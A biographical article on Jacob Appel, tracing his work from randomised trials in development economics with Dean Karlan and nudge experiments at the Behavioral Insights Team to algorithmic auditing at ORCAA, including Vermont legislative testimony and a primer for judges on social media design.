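# Jacob Appel: from development economics to chief strategist of ORCAA

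## Field research in Ghana and "More Than Good Intentions" (to 2011)

Jacob (Jake) Appel is chief strategist of ORCAA (O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing), a firm that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil founded to examine how automated systems can fail and whom they can harm. Appel came to auditing from development economics. He ran field experiments on poverty in Ghana, wrote two books with the economist Dean Karlan, and advised American state and local governments on behavioural science before joining ORCAA. In each job he had to find out what a well-meant programme or a piece of software actually did to the people it affected. He is not the bioethicist and novelist Jacob M. Appel.

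### Mathematics, then Ghana

Appel studied mathematics at Columbia University and then spent two years in Ghana as a field researcher with Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), the organisation that Karlan founded to run experiments on anti-poverty programmes. He studied microcredit, small loans to poor borrowers, usually to run a small business. The fullest account of these years is a few lines of biography in Brainstormin Online's interview, *Jacob Appel Examines Humanitarian Aid From His Book More Than Good Intentions*. Its only date is 2008, when Appel began travelling across Latin America, Africa and Asia to work in the field with IPA and other research organisations. It is unclear whether his two years in Ghana came before 2008 or were part of this travel. By the time of the interview, probably in or near 2011 since it is about the book, he was living in Kolkata, India, and studying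 how small street-market traders make career decisions and manage their businesses.

World Bank economist David McKenzie writes in *Dean Karlan's new book*, published by the bank, that Karlan was a researcher on many of the experiments and that Appel worked for him, carrying out many of them in Ghana.

### What a randomised trial involves

These experiments were randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people or places to a programme by chance so that researchers can attribute later differences to the programme. Suppose 400 market traders in Accra want a loan, and they make an average profit of 100 cedis a week. A computer picks 200 of them at random, and the lender offers loans only to those traders. A year later, their average profit has risen by 18 cedis to 118. But the 200 traders who weren't offered loans now average 112, perhaps because the harvest was good and customers had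 money to spend, so the offer itself added 6 cedis a week.

Suppose also that only half of the chosen traders took the loan. If the offer did nothing for those who turned it down, the whole gain came from the borrowers and was 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 cedis each. Economists call the 6 cedis the intent-to-treat effect and the 12 cedis the effect of treatment on the treated.

The random draw matters because traders who seek loans tend to differ from traders who don't. They may be more ambitious or more desperate, and a lender who compares clients with non-clients will measure that difference along with the loan's effect. Even with a random draw, chance can put the better traders in one group. Researchers therefore calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they see, and they need a very large sample to detect a small effect.

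A field researcher makes sure that an experiment is carried out as planned. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) describes similar work in a savings experiment in the Philippines. Surveyors looked for 3,154 bank clients and interviewed 1,777; most of the people they missed had moved. The researchers trained a team of marketers to visit clients with a fixed script. They also had the bank train its staff to refuse the new account to anyone the draw had left out, since exceptions would have spoiled the comparison, and to explain that a lottery had decided who could try it first. Fewer than ten such people asked for the account.

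### The argument of the book

*More Than Good Intentions*, which Dutton published in April 2011, is Karlan and Appel's account of what such trials had taught economists about poverty. The publisher's summary, in Libris' record of the book, places it between people who want to spend more on aid and people who think fifty years of aid achieved almost nothing. Karlan and Appel thought this debate was too general. In a passage that McKenzie quotes in the World Bank review, they ask the reader to look at individuals. Vijaya makes flower garlands in Chennai and needs a way to stop her husband drinking what she earns. Elizabeth took a broken bone to a herbalist and needs better service at the local hospital. Karlan and Appel argue that if a programme is supposed to solve a problem this specific, somebody can test whether it does, and fix it or drop it if it doesn't.

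They use behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make decisions, to explain why programmes go wrong. Rich and poor people alike put off saving, forget, and give in to temptation. A scheme designed for clients who always act in their long-term interest will disappoint, but a cheap adjustment may fix it. The book's examples include text messages that remind people to save, and a Colombian programme that gave poor families cash and improved on a celebrated Mexican one by changing the timing of the payments.

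An RCT, or the next best thing, can then test whether an adjustment works. In *New School Economics*, Kevin Starr (2011) picks out a study without random assignment as one of the book's best examples. Researchers used the parts of Kerala without mobile coverage as a control group to see how fishermen with phones found better prices for their catch. Karlan and Appel do not accept evaluations that can only produce a favorable result. In *More Than Good Intentions by Dean Karlan and Jacob Appel*, the charity evaluator GiveWell repeats Karlan's story of the first "impact evaluation" of microcredit he ever saw, in which the lender FINCA asked its clients something like: "You are eating better now, compared to before you joined FINCA, yes?"

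Karlan brought the research programme to the partnership, and Appel brought many of the stories about people. McKenzie writes that the authors look at the research through the people Appel had met on his travels, and Publishers Weekly's 2011 review of *More Than Good Intentions* credits Appel with "vivid reportage" from Ghana. One of these people is Mercy, a vendor at Makola market who borrowed as part of a group and had covered too many times for members who failed to repay. Another is Erlyn, who keeps a small shop in the Philippines, and whose pork rinds and sachets of Tang get a long, affectionate description. In GiveWell's retelling, the shop could use only a little capital, so the large, long loans on offer mostly pushed Erlyn deeper into debt. No reviewer says which author drafted which chapters.

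### Loan letters in South Africa

Two experiments in the book show in detail how the method works, and the original papers include more caveats about both than a short summary can.

In September and October 2003, a South African lender mailed loan offers to 53,194 former clients. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues used the mailing in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010) to test how much the look of the letter mattered compared with the price of the loan. The lender sold cash loans to the working poor, typically 1,000 rand (about $150) over four months at an annual rate of roughly 200%. For each client, a computer program randomly chose an interest rate between 3.25% and 11.75% a month and, separately, eight features of the letter. These included a photograph of a smiling man or woman, the number of example loans in a table, a suggested use for the money, a comparison with rival lenders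 and a mention of a mobile phone raffle. Branch staff had instructions to ignore the letters, so the letters could affect only the client's decision to apply.

The researchers also varied the interest rate, so they could compare the effect of each other change with that of a rate cut. About 8.5% of clients applied. Cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point raised that share by 0.3 points. A photograph of a woman rather than a man raised it by nearly 0.6 points, about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. Showing one example loan instead of four had a similar effect, as did suggesting no particular use for the money. Most of the photograph's effect came from male clients, whose application rate rose by about 0.8 points. The estimate for women was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

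Bertrand and colleagues had expected some features to work that did not, such as matching the photograph to the client's race or sex. They also warn that with thirteen variables in the analysis, one would probably look significant by chance. The deadline results contradicted a behavioural theory that short deadlines stop people from putting off a decision. Giving clients two more weeks to reply raised applications by about three percentage points, ten times the effect of a one-point cut in the interest rate.

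Publishers Weekly presented this as a tip for a microloan programme, with "photos of hot chicks on the brochure". But the lender was one of the largest and most profitable in its market, and its clients used the money for food, school fees and old debts as well as for investment. The experiment measured how many people applied. It did not measure whether the men who responded to the photograph were better off with the loan, and persuading people to borrow at 200% a year does not obviously reduce poverty.

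### A locked savings account in the Philippines

The Philippine experiment fits the book's title better. Ashraf and colleagues worked with the Green Bank of Caraga, a rural bank on Mindanao, to design an account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits). Clients chose a goal, either a date or a sum, and could not withdraw money until they reached it, except for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so its only attraction was the restriction on withdrawals. Most clients also bought a small locked money box, and the bank kept the key.

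The researchers randomly assigned half of 4,001 clients to receive the offer, a quarter to receive a visit urging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter to receive nothing. They included the visit-only group because a visit about saving might raise savings even without a new account. Of the 710 clients who got the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account.

Before the offers went out, surveyors had asked each client to choose between 200 pesos today and 300 in a month. Some minutes later, they asked the client to choose between 200 pesos in six months and 300 in seven. Someone who takes the smaller, earlier sum in the first case but waits in the second is impatient only about the present, and may know it. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. Among men, the difference was small and could easily have been due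 to chance.

After a year, clients in the offer group had on average 411 pesos (about $8) more in the bank than the control group. The starting balance was around 500 pesos. This intent-to-treat figure includes clients who declined the offer. Assuming the offer affected savings only through the accounts, dividing by the share of clients who accepted gives an effect of about 1,500 pesos per account. That average covers very unequal savers, since half of the accounts never received a second deposit. Clients chose to roll over all but one of the 110 accounts whose date came up within the year.

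The headline increase of 81% is barely significant at the 10% level, a loose statistical standard. Compared with clients who had only the visit, the average gain was 288 pesos, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The evidence for the lock is stronger when the researchers count savers instead of pesos, which stops a few large balances from swaying the result. Clients offered the account were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to raise their savings by at least a fifth, and 6 points more likely than clients who had only the visit. Both differences are statistically significant. The balances cover only one bank, so cash that clients moved there from home would count as new saving.

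Appel reported on these experiments but did not design them. He is not an author of either paper or one of the research assistants the authors thank. The loan letters went out in 2003, and the savings study's twelve-month balances date from July 2004, four years before the first date in Appel's biography.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked the book, but many of them had ties to the work it describes. Starr called it "a gem" and disclosed that his foundation, Mulago, funds IPA. McKenzie recommended it as the book to give relatives who don't understand what an evaluator does, and disclosed that a page and a half of it covers McKenzie's own research. Some of the endorsements on the Penguin Random House page come from fellow experimenters, including Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the loan-letter paper. These ties don't make the praise insincere, but the reviewers' reservations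 are more informative than their praise.

Reviewers questioned how much a collection of small trials can achieve. McKenzie wrote in the World Bank review that saving a little more and staying a little healthier matter, but leave open how far the experiments go beyond relieving poverty toward actual development. Publishers Weekly thought the tweaks could look "faddish and insufficient" beside the needs of poor countries. The development blog Aid Thoughts, in *Some thoughts on More Than Good Intentions*, found the chapters on credit and saving strong but those on schooling and farming thin, because Karlan and Appel rely almost entirely on experiments and pass over decades of other research.

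GiveWell worried, more practically, that a donor might finish the book without knowing the difference between a promising idea and a proven one. The book closes with seven ideas that excite its authors, including deworming, chlorine dispensers, reminders to save and commitment devices like the SEED account. GiveWell thought that immunisation, insecticide-treated bed nets and tuberculosis treatment had much better records, both in trials and on a national scale. It also wanted trials to compare programmes with giving people the same money in cash. This second objection seems to me harder to answer, since a programme that costs money should do more than improve on no programme at all.

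### The verdict on microcredit

Reviewers disagreed about the book's treatment of microfinance, Appel's own subject. GiveWell considered the microfinance chapters the best extended discussion it had seen, and concluded from them that a loan can help one person and harm another. Starr complained that Karlan "pulls his punches". According to Starr, the book reports that women running businesses in Sri Lanka were often worse off after borrowing and that poorer entrepreneurs in South Africa saw no effect, but it does not call the enthusiasm for microcredit misplaced. Starr argued that the research method should produce more definite conclusions if it is as powerful as its champions believe.

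Better evidence came in 2015, when the *American Economic Journal: Applied Economics* published six RCTs of microcredit together, from Bosnia and Herzegovina, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. Karlan co-wrote the Mexican study and introduced the set with Abhijit Banerjee and Jonathan Zinman. They judged the effects modestly positive but not transformative. Some borrowers started or enlarged a business, and households gained some freedom in how they earned and spent. But the trials did not show the rise in average income that microcredit's promoters had advertised, or widespread harm. The caution that irritated Starr therefore held up rather well, about both benefits and harms. In several of the six places most eligible households did not borrow, as readers of the book's chapter on borrowing, subtitled "why the taxi driver didn't take a loan", might have expected.

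## "Failing in the Field", Princeton and the Behavioral Insights Team (2011 to about 2020)

Most of the experiments that Karlan and Appel described in *More Than Good Intentions* had produced an answer, but Karlan had also run many that hadn't. Karlan and Appel's *Failing in the Field* (2016) is a short book about some of those, and about similar failures that other researchers volunteered. Appel was a student again when it came out. Princeton SPIA's *Failing in the Field* (2016), a notice from that week, lists him as a current candidate for the master's degree in public affairs (MPA) at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs.

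Karlan and Appel had met through a failed loan study in Ghana, on which Appel was a research assistant in 2006. Karlan and others launched the study, as he and Appel put it, "a tad earlier than we should have". Appel was therefore working on the Ghana research at least two years before the travels that his early biography dates to 2008.

### Why write about failed studies

Karlan explains in Innovations for Poverty Action's *Why I Wrote a Book About My Failures* that researchers normally mark such a project "canceled" and never write it up. The next team with the same idea can't find out that somebody has already tried it, so it spends more money repeating the same mistakes.

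Karlan counts a study as failed if it set out to answer a particular question and could not, either because the plan was faulty or because events disrupted a good one. A sound study that finds no effect has not failed. Suppose a lender offers 500 traders a bookkeeping course, 450 attend, and a year later they earn no more than the control group. The lender has learned that the course does little for incomes and can stop paying for it. If only five traders attend, the two groups will also earn the same, but the lender will learn only that traders don't want the course, not whether it works.

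Null results often go unpublished too. In McGonegal's *When Field Research Goes Wrong*, an MIT alumni podcast, Karlan complains that journals are reluctant to accept them, although learning that a plausible idea had no effect is as important as learning that it had one. Rejecting these studies makes programmes look more effective in print than they are. Publishing failed studies wouldn't change anyone's estimate of a programme's effect, but it would help people plan the next trial.

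### Five kinds of failure

Karlan and Appel sort the failures into five kinds, starting with an unsuitable setting. In India, a microlender planned to offer loans for chicks, which borrowers would raise and sell. A supplier and a distributor would visit the villages by truck on fixed dates. A software upgrade at the lender, unrelated to the research, took longer than planned and delayed the launch until the monsoon, when rain blocks roads and makes chickens harder to raise. The team went ahead anyway. David McKenzie adds in the World Bank's *Book Review* that the team had put the poultry loan together in a hurry after a sugarcane project fell through. Equipment can also be the problem. Loan officers at Arariwa, a Peruvian microfinance bank, were confident they could borrow televisions and DVD players to show clients a course on managing money. Halfway through, an audit found that almost none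 had managed to borrow them.

The same chapter covers researchers who don't give up soon enough. Billy Jack, Tavneet Suri and Chris Woodruff spent nearly three years trying to test a loan that shopkeepers could use to buy stock by mobile phone. The bank's software couldn't handle the product, then the bank set a much higher interest rate than the researchers had agreed to, and then the phone software failed. The team ran three baseline surveys and had to discard them all. Karlan and Appel suggest that deciding when to stop may be the hardest intellectual problem in running a field study.

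Flaws in technical design can ruin a comparison before anyone collects data. A marketing firm that was supposed to split a list of donors at random sorted it by date of last donation and cut it in half. Everyone in the treatment group had therefore given more recently than anyone in the control group, and might well have given more regardless of the treatment. Karlan and Appel's chapter *Youth Savings* describes an experiment with a group savings account and a ten-week money-management course in Ugandan church youth clubs, where it was hard to identify participants. Few members had official documents, and when staff called the names, friends covered for anyone who was absent. McKenzie mentions a survey that paid respondents a couple of dollars through games, which tempted other people to impersonate them.

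Problems with partner organisations often start with staff below the directors who signed the agreement. Bank tellers ignored a script about a new product because it slowed down the queue. Another lender asked its loan officers to teach health and business skills when clients came to make repayments. Shortly before the study began, the lender cut its orientation for new borrowers from 24 hours to eight. Much of the orientation had been about the importance of paying on time. Repayment rates fell at once, and the officers had to split their time between teaching and chasing debts.

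In one example of a survey error, a program meant to shuffle the questions instead skipped one for half the sample. Takahashi (2018), an economist at Sophia University who reviewed the book for a Japanese journal, highlights surveyors who made up some of the answers to a three-hour interview. Takahashi also mentions an example from McKenzie's own research, in which remote scanners for counting a shop's stock turned out to be slower, more expensive and less accurate than the usual method.

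Low participation can mean that too few people apply, or that too few of those who get an offer take it up. Low take-up shrinks the measured gap between the groups. In the earlier example of the market traders, half took the loan, so a gain of 12 cedis each became a gap of 6 between the groups. If one in ten had taken it, the gap would have been 1.2 cedis. The sample needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving take-up means recruiting four times as many people, and cutting it to a tenth means recruiting a hundred times as many. In the Peruvian study, 1% of the groups assigned to the course completed it, so no affordable sample would have been large enough.

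### The loan study in Accra

The study on which Karlan and Appel met is an example of both low participation and an unsuitable setting. Critics thought microcredit was too expensive for poor people, and lenders replied that small loans cost a lot to make. Opportunity International Savings and Loans (OISL), one of Ghana's largest microlenders, wanted to know how its interest rate affected its revenue and the kind of client it reached.

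Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rate Sensitivity in Ghana* describes the plan. Karlan, Christopher Udry and Jonathan Zinman divided 12 busy commercial areas of Accra into 180 clusters with 3,824 business owners. They randomly assigned each cluster an annual interest rate of 24%, 31%, 38% (the lender's usual price) or 45%. Credit officers went door to door, asked six questions to estimate how poor each owner was, and handed over a flyer showing the rate.

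OISL had previously lent only to groups whose members were liable for one another's debts. Both the individual loan and the door-to-door selling were new, so the team tried out the routine in one branch first. This pilot ran long enough to test the marketing but ended before anyone could watch a client go through the application process. The researchers thought that process didn't need testing because the new loan resembled the old ones and experienced staff would handle it.

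About 15% of the owners came to a branch to ask about the loan, more than in the pilot, but only 4.7% started an application, 1.8% finished one and 0.9% took a loan. Applicants had to find a guarantor with enough income to cover the debt, which most found difficult. They also had to bring extensive paperwork to the branch in person and wait for a loan officer to inspect the business. OISL's staff handled the applications on top of their ordinary work, and an application took a month and a half on average, for loans that could be as short as three months.

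The lender made only about 30 loans, seven or eight at each interest rate. If one rate had attracted five borrowers and another eleven, chance could easily have explained the difference. So the researchers could not tell how much traders in Accra cared about the price of credit, or whether the poorest cared most.

Following the pilot's clients until they received the money would have taken perhaps two more months and would probably have exposed both the guarantor problem and the delays. The South African letters, by comparison, offered cash loans to the lender's former clients, who knew the firm and its application process, and 8.5% of them applied. Innovations for Poverty Action notes that a similar interest-rate study later succeeded in Mexico.

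### Compulsory insurance in India

The Indian study tested a remedy for adverse selection. When health insurance is voluntary, people who expect to be ill are more eager to buy it, so claims may exceed premiums, forcing the insurer to raise its price or withdraw. Selling the policy as part of a loan should bring in healthy clients too. SKS Microfinance, then the largest microlender in India, also hoped the policy would protect it from defaults caused by hospital bills.

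For *Bundling Health Insurance and Microfinance in India* (2014), Banerjee, Duflo and Hornbeck randomly chose 101 of 201 villages. From June 2007, SKS required clients there to buy health insurance when they renewed a loan. The policy typically cost 525 rupees (about $13), which SKS added to a loan that averaged 8,000 rupees. It covered hospital stays and maternity, on which households had spent an average of 603 rupees in the previous year, so the price looked fair. But they had spent about 4,670 rupees on health altogether, most of which the policy would not have covered.

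SKS had planned to insure all existing clients at once, and limited the rule to loan renewals only after they rebelled. Many remained opposed after an educational campaign. In the comparison villages, 71% of clients took out a new loan within about a year, against 55% in the insurance villages. This 16-percentage-point gap understates the reaction, because SKS phased the rule in and only about 73% of clients faced it when their old loan ran out. If the rule didn't affect the rest, the drop among clients who did face it was 22 points (16 ÷ 0.73).

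SKS made the insurance voluntary in October 2008, and 29 clients in the sample bought it. Enrolment stopped in March 2009. Many of the clients who had left had not returned by the follow-up survey, when SKS's records still showed a 16-point gap in the share with a loan. The gap was about eight points according to clients' own answers.

Adverse selection never appeared. Clients in poor health and women likely to have a baby were no more likely than others to accept the insurance. Clients were right to be wary, because SKS and its partner, the insurer ICICI-Lombard, ran the scheme so badly that many clients never received the documents they needed to use it, and very few got any money back.

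Karlan and Appel trace the problems to the launch. Everyone involved assumed, without checking, that clients would see fairly priced insurance as a perk. Offering the policy voluntarily in a handful of villages would have shown how few people wanted it, and a few trial claims would have revealed that paperwork was missing.

It is less obvious that the study failed. According to *Providing Health Insurance through Microfinance Networks in Rural Karnataka, India*, a summary from the economists' research network J-PAL, the study aimed to measure effects on health care use and spending as well as take-up. So few people could use the insurance that the researchers had little chance of learning how it affected health. But they found clear evidence that many borrowers would rather lose a loan than buy the policy. They also studied how losing microcredit affected the clients who dropped out, and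 early results showed significant harm to those clients' businesses. Karlan counts a study as failed when it cannot answer its original question, regardless of what else it finds.

### What a pilot costs

McKenzie read the book in an hour and was struck by how mundane the failures were. Teams launched products too soon, gave partner staff extra work that the staff didn't do, or made mistakes programming a survey. McKenzie thought this made the stories more worth sharing, since researchers may keep quiet about mistakes that look obvious afterwards. The World Bank's blog started a series with Karlan and Appel on other people's failures.

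Most of these problems would have come up in a proper pilot. Takahashi agrees, but admits that in seven field experiments in Asia and Africa, he or she tested only the questionnaires in advance, not the experiments themselves, for lack of time and money. If this is common, advice to run a pilot will achieve little unless funders pay for one. Takahashi recommends rereading the checklist in the book's appendix before each study, which costs little. Bogdanova (2019), in a Russian review, doubts that any checklist could cover so many causes of failure, and would like every published study to include a section on what went wrong.

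McKenzie's main criticism was that all the examples came from work with non-governmental organisations. McKenzie was using the term loosely, since the Indian partners were a microlender and an insurance company, but none of the book's cases had a government partner. Governments, which Appel worked with in his next known job, have their own bureaucracy and politics and give researchers less control over what happens.

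### Nudges for American cities

Princeton University Press issued Karlan and Appel's book in paperback in February 2019. According to the paperback's author note, Appel was by then designing and running field experiments with the Behavioral Insights Team (BIT), a company that began as a British government unit for applying behavioural science to public services. According to his ORCAA biography, he also advised state and local governments on using "nudges" in public-facing programmes and testing them with randomised experiments. The biography also confirms that he completed the Princeton degree. Neither source gives the dates he joined or left BIT, or names a trial he ran.

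A nudge steers people towards one option by changing how an organisation presents a choice, without forbidding any option or changing what it costs. The photograph on the South African loan letter was a nudge, but the cut in the interest rate was not, because it made the loan cheaper.

The Behavioral Insights Team's *Behavioral Insights for Cities* (2016) describes how BIT tested nudges with six American cities, with funding from Bloomberg Philanthropies. The trials are not Appel's, since he was at Princeton at the time, but they give a fair idea of the job at BIT. The New Orleans health department wanted low-income residents who hadn't seen a primary care doctor for over two years to accept a free appointment. It already had a text-message service, so a trial needed only different wordings, random assignment of residents to each one, and a count of the people who replied "yes".

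The trial included 21,442 people. Of those who got a plain invitation, 1.0% agreed. Telling people that they had been selected raised this to 1.4%, while asking them to look after themselves for the sake of the people they loved lowered it to 0.7%. BIT correctly describes the best message as 40% more effective, which amounts to four more replies per thousand texts. The response was about as low as the take-up of loans in Accra, but the city could text thousands of people at no extra cost, so it could detect a difference that small.

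People who replied did not necessarily visit a doctor. In San Jose, BIT and the city emailed half of the city's employees about a subsidised transport pass. Eleven times as many of them registered for the first time as in the group that received the usual information, but two months later BIT found no significant difference in how much the two groups travelled.

BIT's trial in Denver, with 32,866 businesses, had a different limitation in that it could not show which change to a letter had worked. The city's old letter urged firms to "Go Green!" by filing taxes online, and 1.7% of recipients registered. A new letter told them that most of their peers already had an online account, and 3.4% registered. BIT credits the appeal to what others do, but the new letter also differed in a few other ways. The South African researchers could separate such effects because they had randomised each feature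 independently.

BIT ran many of these trials. Apolitical's *Seven behavioural insights tips from pioneering cities* (2019) counts 99 experiments in 37 American cities over three years. A later analysis pooled 165 trials from BIT's North American office and a federal counterpart. Michael Hallsworth, who ran the BIT office, said in a BIT statement that the analysis confirmed "the real benefit of nudges for public services".

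Cities often missed out on that benefit. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials that BIT ran in 30 cities between 2015 and 2019, and found that the city went on to use the nudge in 27% of cases. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), a People Lab policy brief on the same research, notes that all of these trials had a clear control group and tested light changes, such as a rewritten letter, so expense is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. DellaVigna and colleagues found that the strength of the evidence didn't strongly predict adoption either. The strongest predictor was whether the city had tested the nudge in a message it was already sending, because staff could then carry on with the new version. When BIT and the city had created a new mailing for the trial, somebody had to decide to keep sending it, and usually nobody did.

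## Joining ORCAA and the work done there (about 2020 to 2026)

Appel joined ORCAA after BIT. Cathy O'Neil's disappointment after a lawsuit in Illinois helped shape the firm. It was similar to the disappointment of seeing American cities test a better letter and then stop sending it, as they often did.

### From a payday lender to an auditing firm

O'Neil has a doctorate in mathematics from Harvard and worked at the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. Amstat News (2023) reports that she became a data scientist in online advertising in 2011, joined the Occupy Wall Street protests, and became alarmed by her new profession. She thought predicting people's futures from their pasts made lucky people luckier and unlucky people unluckier.

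Her book on the subject, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, came out in September 2016. Some of the systems that worried her were simple. In SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)*, a podcast from July 2026, she blames secrecy, the lack of anyone responsible for mistakes, and people's inability to opt out. One of her examples is a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, which some judges have used to set longer sentences. The score can be as simple as a questionnaire with points for each answer.

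While writing the book, O'Neil worked for the Illinois attorney general on a case against a payday lender that made its borrowers buy insurance. With the insurance included, the loans cost more than 500% a year, when the legal limit was about 36%. When questioned, the lender's employees claimed to have forgotten how the business ran, but O'Neil could reconstruct it from the loan data. The company settled, and she helped work out what it owed its customers. After that, nobody used her measure of the harm, because no rule required other lenders to calculate it. She thought they should all have to report it every quarter.

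She started ORCAA in October 2016 to develop measures like this and show regulators how to use them. She also expected companies to hire her once they realised that their hiring software might break anti-discrimination law, but few were worried. She recalls warning executives at the health care company Optum that their algorithms might be unfair to black patients. They declined to pay for her help, and later the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about racial bias in an Optum algorithm.

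### What an algorithmic audit examines

ORCAA defines an algorithmic audit as an assessment of the risks of an automated system in one specific use, with its own purpose, users and affected people. A program that ranks job applicants might work well for warehouse jobs and badly for nursing, so a single verdict could mislead employers in either field. The auditors list the people with a stake in the system and their concerns in a table called the Ethical Matrix, which helps them decide what to test. The client receives a report on the main risks, with advice on measuring and reducing them.

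O'Neil told SuperDataScience that she really audits bureaucracies. The payday lender had no algorithm in the usual sense, but its staff followed rules, and she could use the data to find out how those rules affected people.

Most of the harm that interests her is visible only across a group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for a job, and the software picks 200 of the men and 140 of the women for interviews. At the men's rate, 60 more women would have been interviewed. No individual woman can prove she would have been one of the 60, since the software also turned down 800 men. But with records for all 2,000 applicants, an auditor can show the gap, and a court can estimate what the company owes the women as a group.

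An RCT has the same limitation, because it can show that a loan offer raised average profits without showing which traders gained. The auditor's job is harder in one respect, because applicants' sex isn't randomly assigned and the auditor has to check whether some legitimate difference between the groups explains the gap.

### Appel's arrival

Appel joined ORCAA between February 2019, when the paperback of *Failing in the Field* placed him at BIT, and April 2021, when he appeared before a Vermont legislative committee as the firm's chief strategist. A short news item on ORCAA's website, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions* (Appel, 2020), suggests that he was there by early 2020. It links to an interview O'Neil had given to the research group AlgorithmWatch and is dated 6 February, though the post could have been backdated. His biography on the site says that he worked at BIT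 before ORCAA, but does not give a starting date or earlier job title, or explain how he met O'Neil.

According to the biography, Appel conducts audits and specialises in designing tests of how well algorithms perform and how they affect people. Cantarini and David interviewed him in December 2023 for *Entrevista com Jacob Appel, por Paola Cantarini*. He called O'Neil his business partner and described the company as a way to put some of the ideas in her book into practice. He said the field was so new when the company started that nobody had settled what an algorithmic audit was.

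### Companies, attorneys general and insurance commissioners

In that interview, Appel divided ORCAA's work by who requests it. Companies commission what he called voluntary audits, usually because they fear a lawsuit or bad publicity. Some of these audits are required by law, though. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools used to hire people in or from the city, and ORCAA sells these audits to both employers and software vendors. The sample report on its website covers a fictional company, NewCo, and its hiring tool, which is also fictional.

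State attorneys general hire ORCAA to help investigate companies they suspect of breaking the law. Appel gave the hypothetical example of a student lender that uses AI to assess applicants. If an attorney general suspected the lender of violating fair-lending rules, ORCAA could look for evidence in its data. The law may be unclear. A landlord can't choose tenants by race, for example, but Appel said it was an open question whether software complies if it never sees an applicant's race and relies on other information that closely tracks it.

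O'Neil's payday case predates the firm, but it shows what such an investigation can achieve. She told SuperDataScience that it is one of the few cases she is free to discuss, because the settlement is public.

ORCAA also helps regulators write rules for a whole industry. Each American state regulates its own insurers, and Appel said the firm had worked with two state insurance commissioners, whom he did not name, over the previous year. A state legislature may forbid insurers to discriminate unfairly through AI but not define how to measure discrimination. The commissioner then has to choose which groups and outcomes to compare and how large a gap is acceptable. *Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024) proposes a procedure for such comparisons.

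This is the closest ORCAA has come to O'Neil's original plan, since a rule applies to every insurer in the state and stays in force after the consultants leave. Appel saw a benefit in having fifty regulators, because states can try different rules and learn from one another. But a national insurer may have to satisfy several definitions of fairness at once.

ORCAA's clients have changed since that interview. O'Neil said in 2026 that its private clients disappeared after Donald Trump's re-election, because most had come to her out of fear of regulators or lawsuits. Federal agencies also stopped working with the firm. It continued to work with attorneys general and with law firms on class actions, and O'Neil founded a nonprofit, OCEAN, to analyse data for lawyers whose clients couldn't afford her fees. She decided to do so after a TikTok representative asked her for the third time to help defend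 the company against claims that it had harmed young women, which she refused to do. She is more hopeful about new state laws that take effect in 2027, including one in Illinois that requires audits.

### Testimony in Vermont

The Vermont Legislature lists Appel as a witness in a session on AI and automated decision systems on 28 April 2021, alongside Tom Adams, ORCAA's chief operating officer and general counsel. The House Committee on Energy and Technology had two related bills before it: *H.263* (2021), on automated decision systems that the state develops, uses or buys, and H.410, on the state's use and oversight of AI more generally. The legislature filed Appel's presentation under H.410.

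The committee merged the bills. The sponsor, Brian Cina, says in *AI Bill moves to VT Senate*, a statement from the Vermont consumer group VPIRG, that the merger followed a year of testimony and that the House passed the combined bill unanimously. The House version would have created a commission to list the state's uses of AI, set standards for them and write a code of ethics.

The final law took a somewhat different form. The Vermont Legislature's *Act No. 132* (2022) set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence inside the state's technology agency, with a director and an advisory council. The division reviews the AI the state government builds, uses or buys, and the agency must inventory all the state's automated decision systems.

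The inventory matters for auditing, because a state can't examine software if it doesn't know that one of its departments has bought it. But the legislature's summary of the act mentions no outside audits. So many witnesses testified over a year that it is impossible to say how much ORCAA's testimony contributed.

### A primer for judges

By 2023 Appel was also concerned about social media. He told Cantarini and David that Americans of all parties agreed children should not develop eating disorders from what they saw on Instagram, but that legislators had still found it hard to act.

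*Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a February 2026 guide for judges, explains much of the difficulty. Appel wrote it with Costello, Kavanaugh and four others, contributing expertise in evaluating algorithms and the design of platforms. The guide was a collaboration between Michigan State University's law school and STRIPED, a Harvard programme for preventing eating disorders.

American law gives platforms two strong defences. The First Amendment protects speech, including a publisher's choice of what to print, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The primer therefore separates content, which users and advertisers upload, from design, which is how the platform ranks and displays it. Design includes features such as autoplay and endless feeds.

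An engagement-based feed predicts which posts will hold a user's attention, shows those first, and uses the user's reaction to make its next prediction. Costello and colleagues compare it to a grocery store that rearranges its shelves for each customer. If a shopper lingers over the candy, the store lengthens the candy aisle and makes the exit harder to see. The store is responsible for that arrangement even though it did not make the candy.

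They group the harms to young people into three types. Exposure harms come from violent, sexual or otherwise damaging material that a child did not look for. Escalation harms occur when a feed moves from ordinary material to more extreme material, for example from fitness videos to advice on starving oneself. Engagement harms, such as lost sleep and compulsive checking, occur when a child finds it hard to stop.

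In some cases, courts have accepted the distinction between content and design. Three young men died in a crash at 123 miles an hour while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Section 230 did not block their parents' claim, because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted. But in 2024 the same court rejected a product-design claim over anonymous messages that tormented a teenager, reasoning that letting people post anonymously was a publisher's decision.

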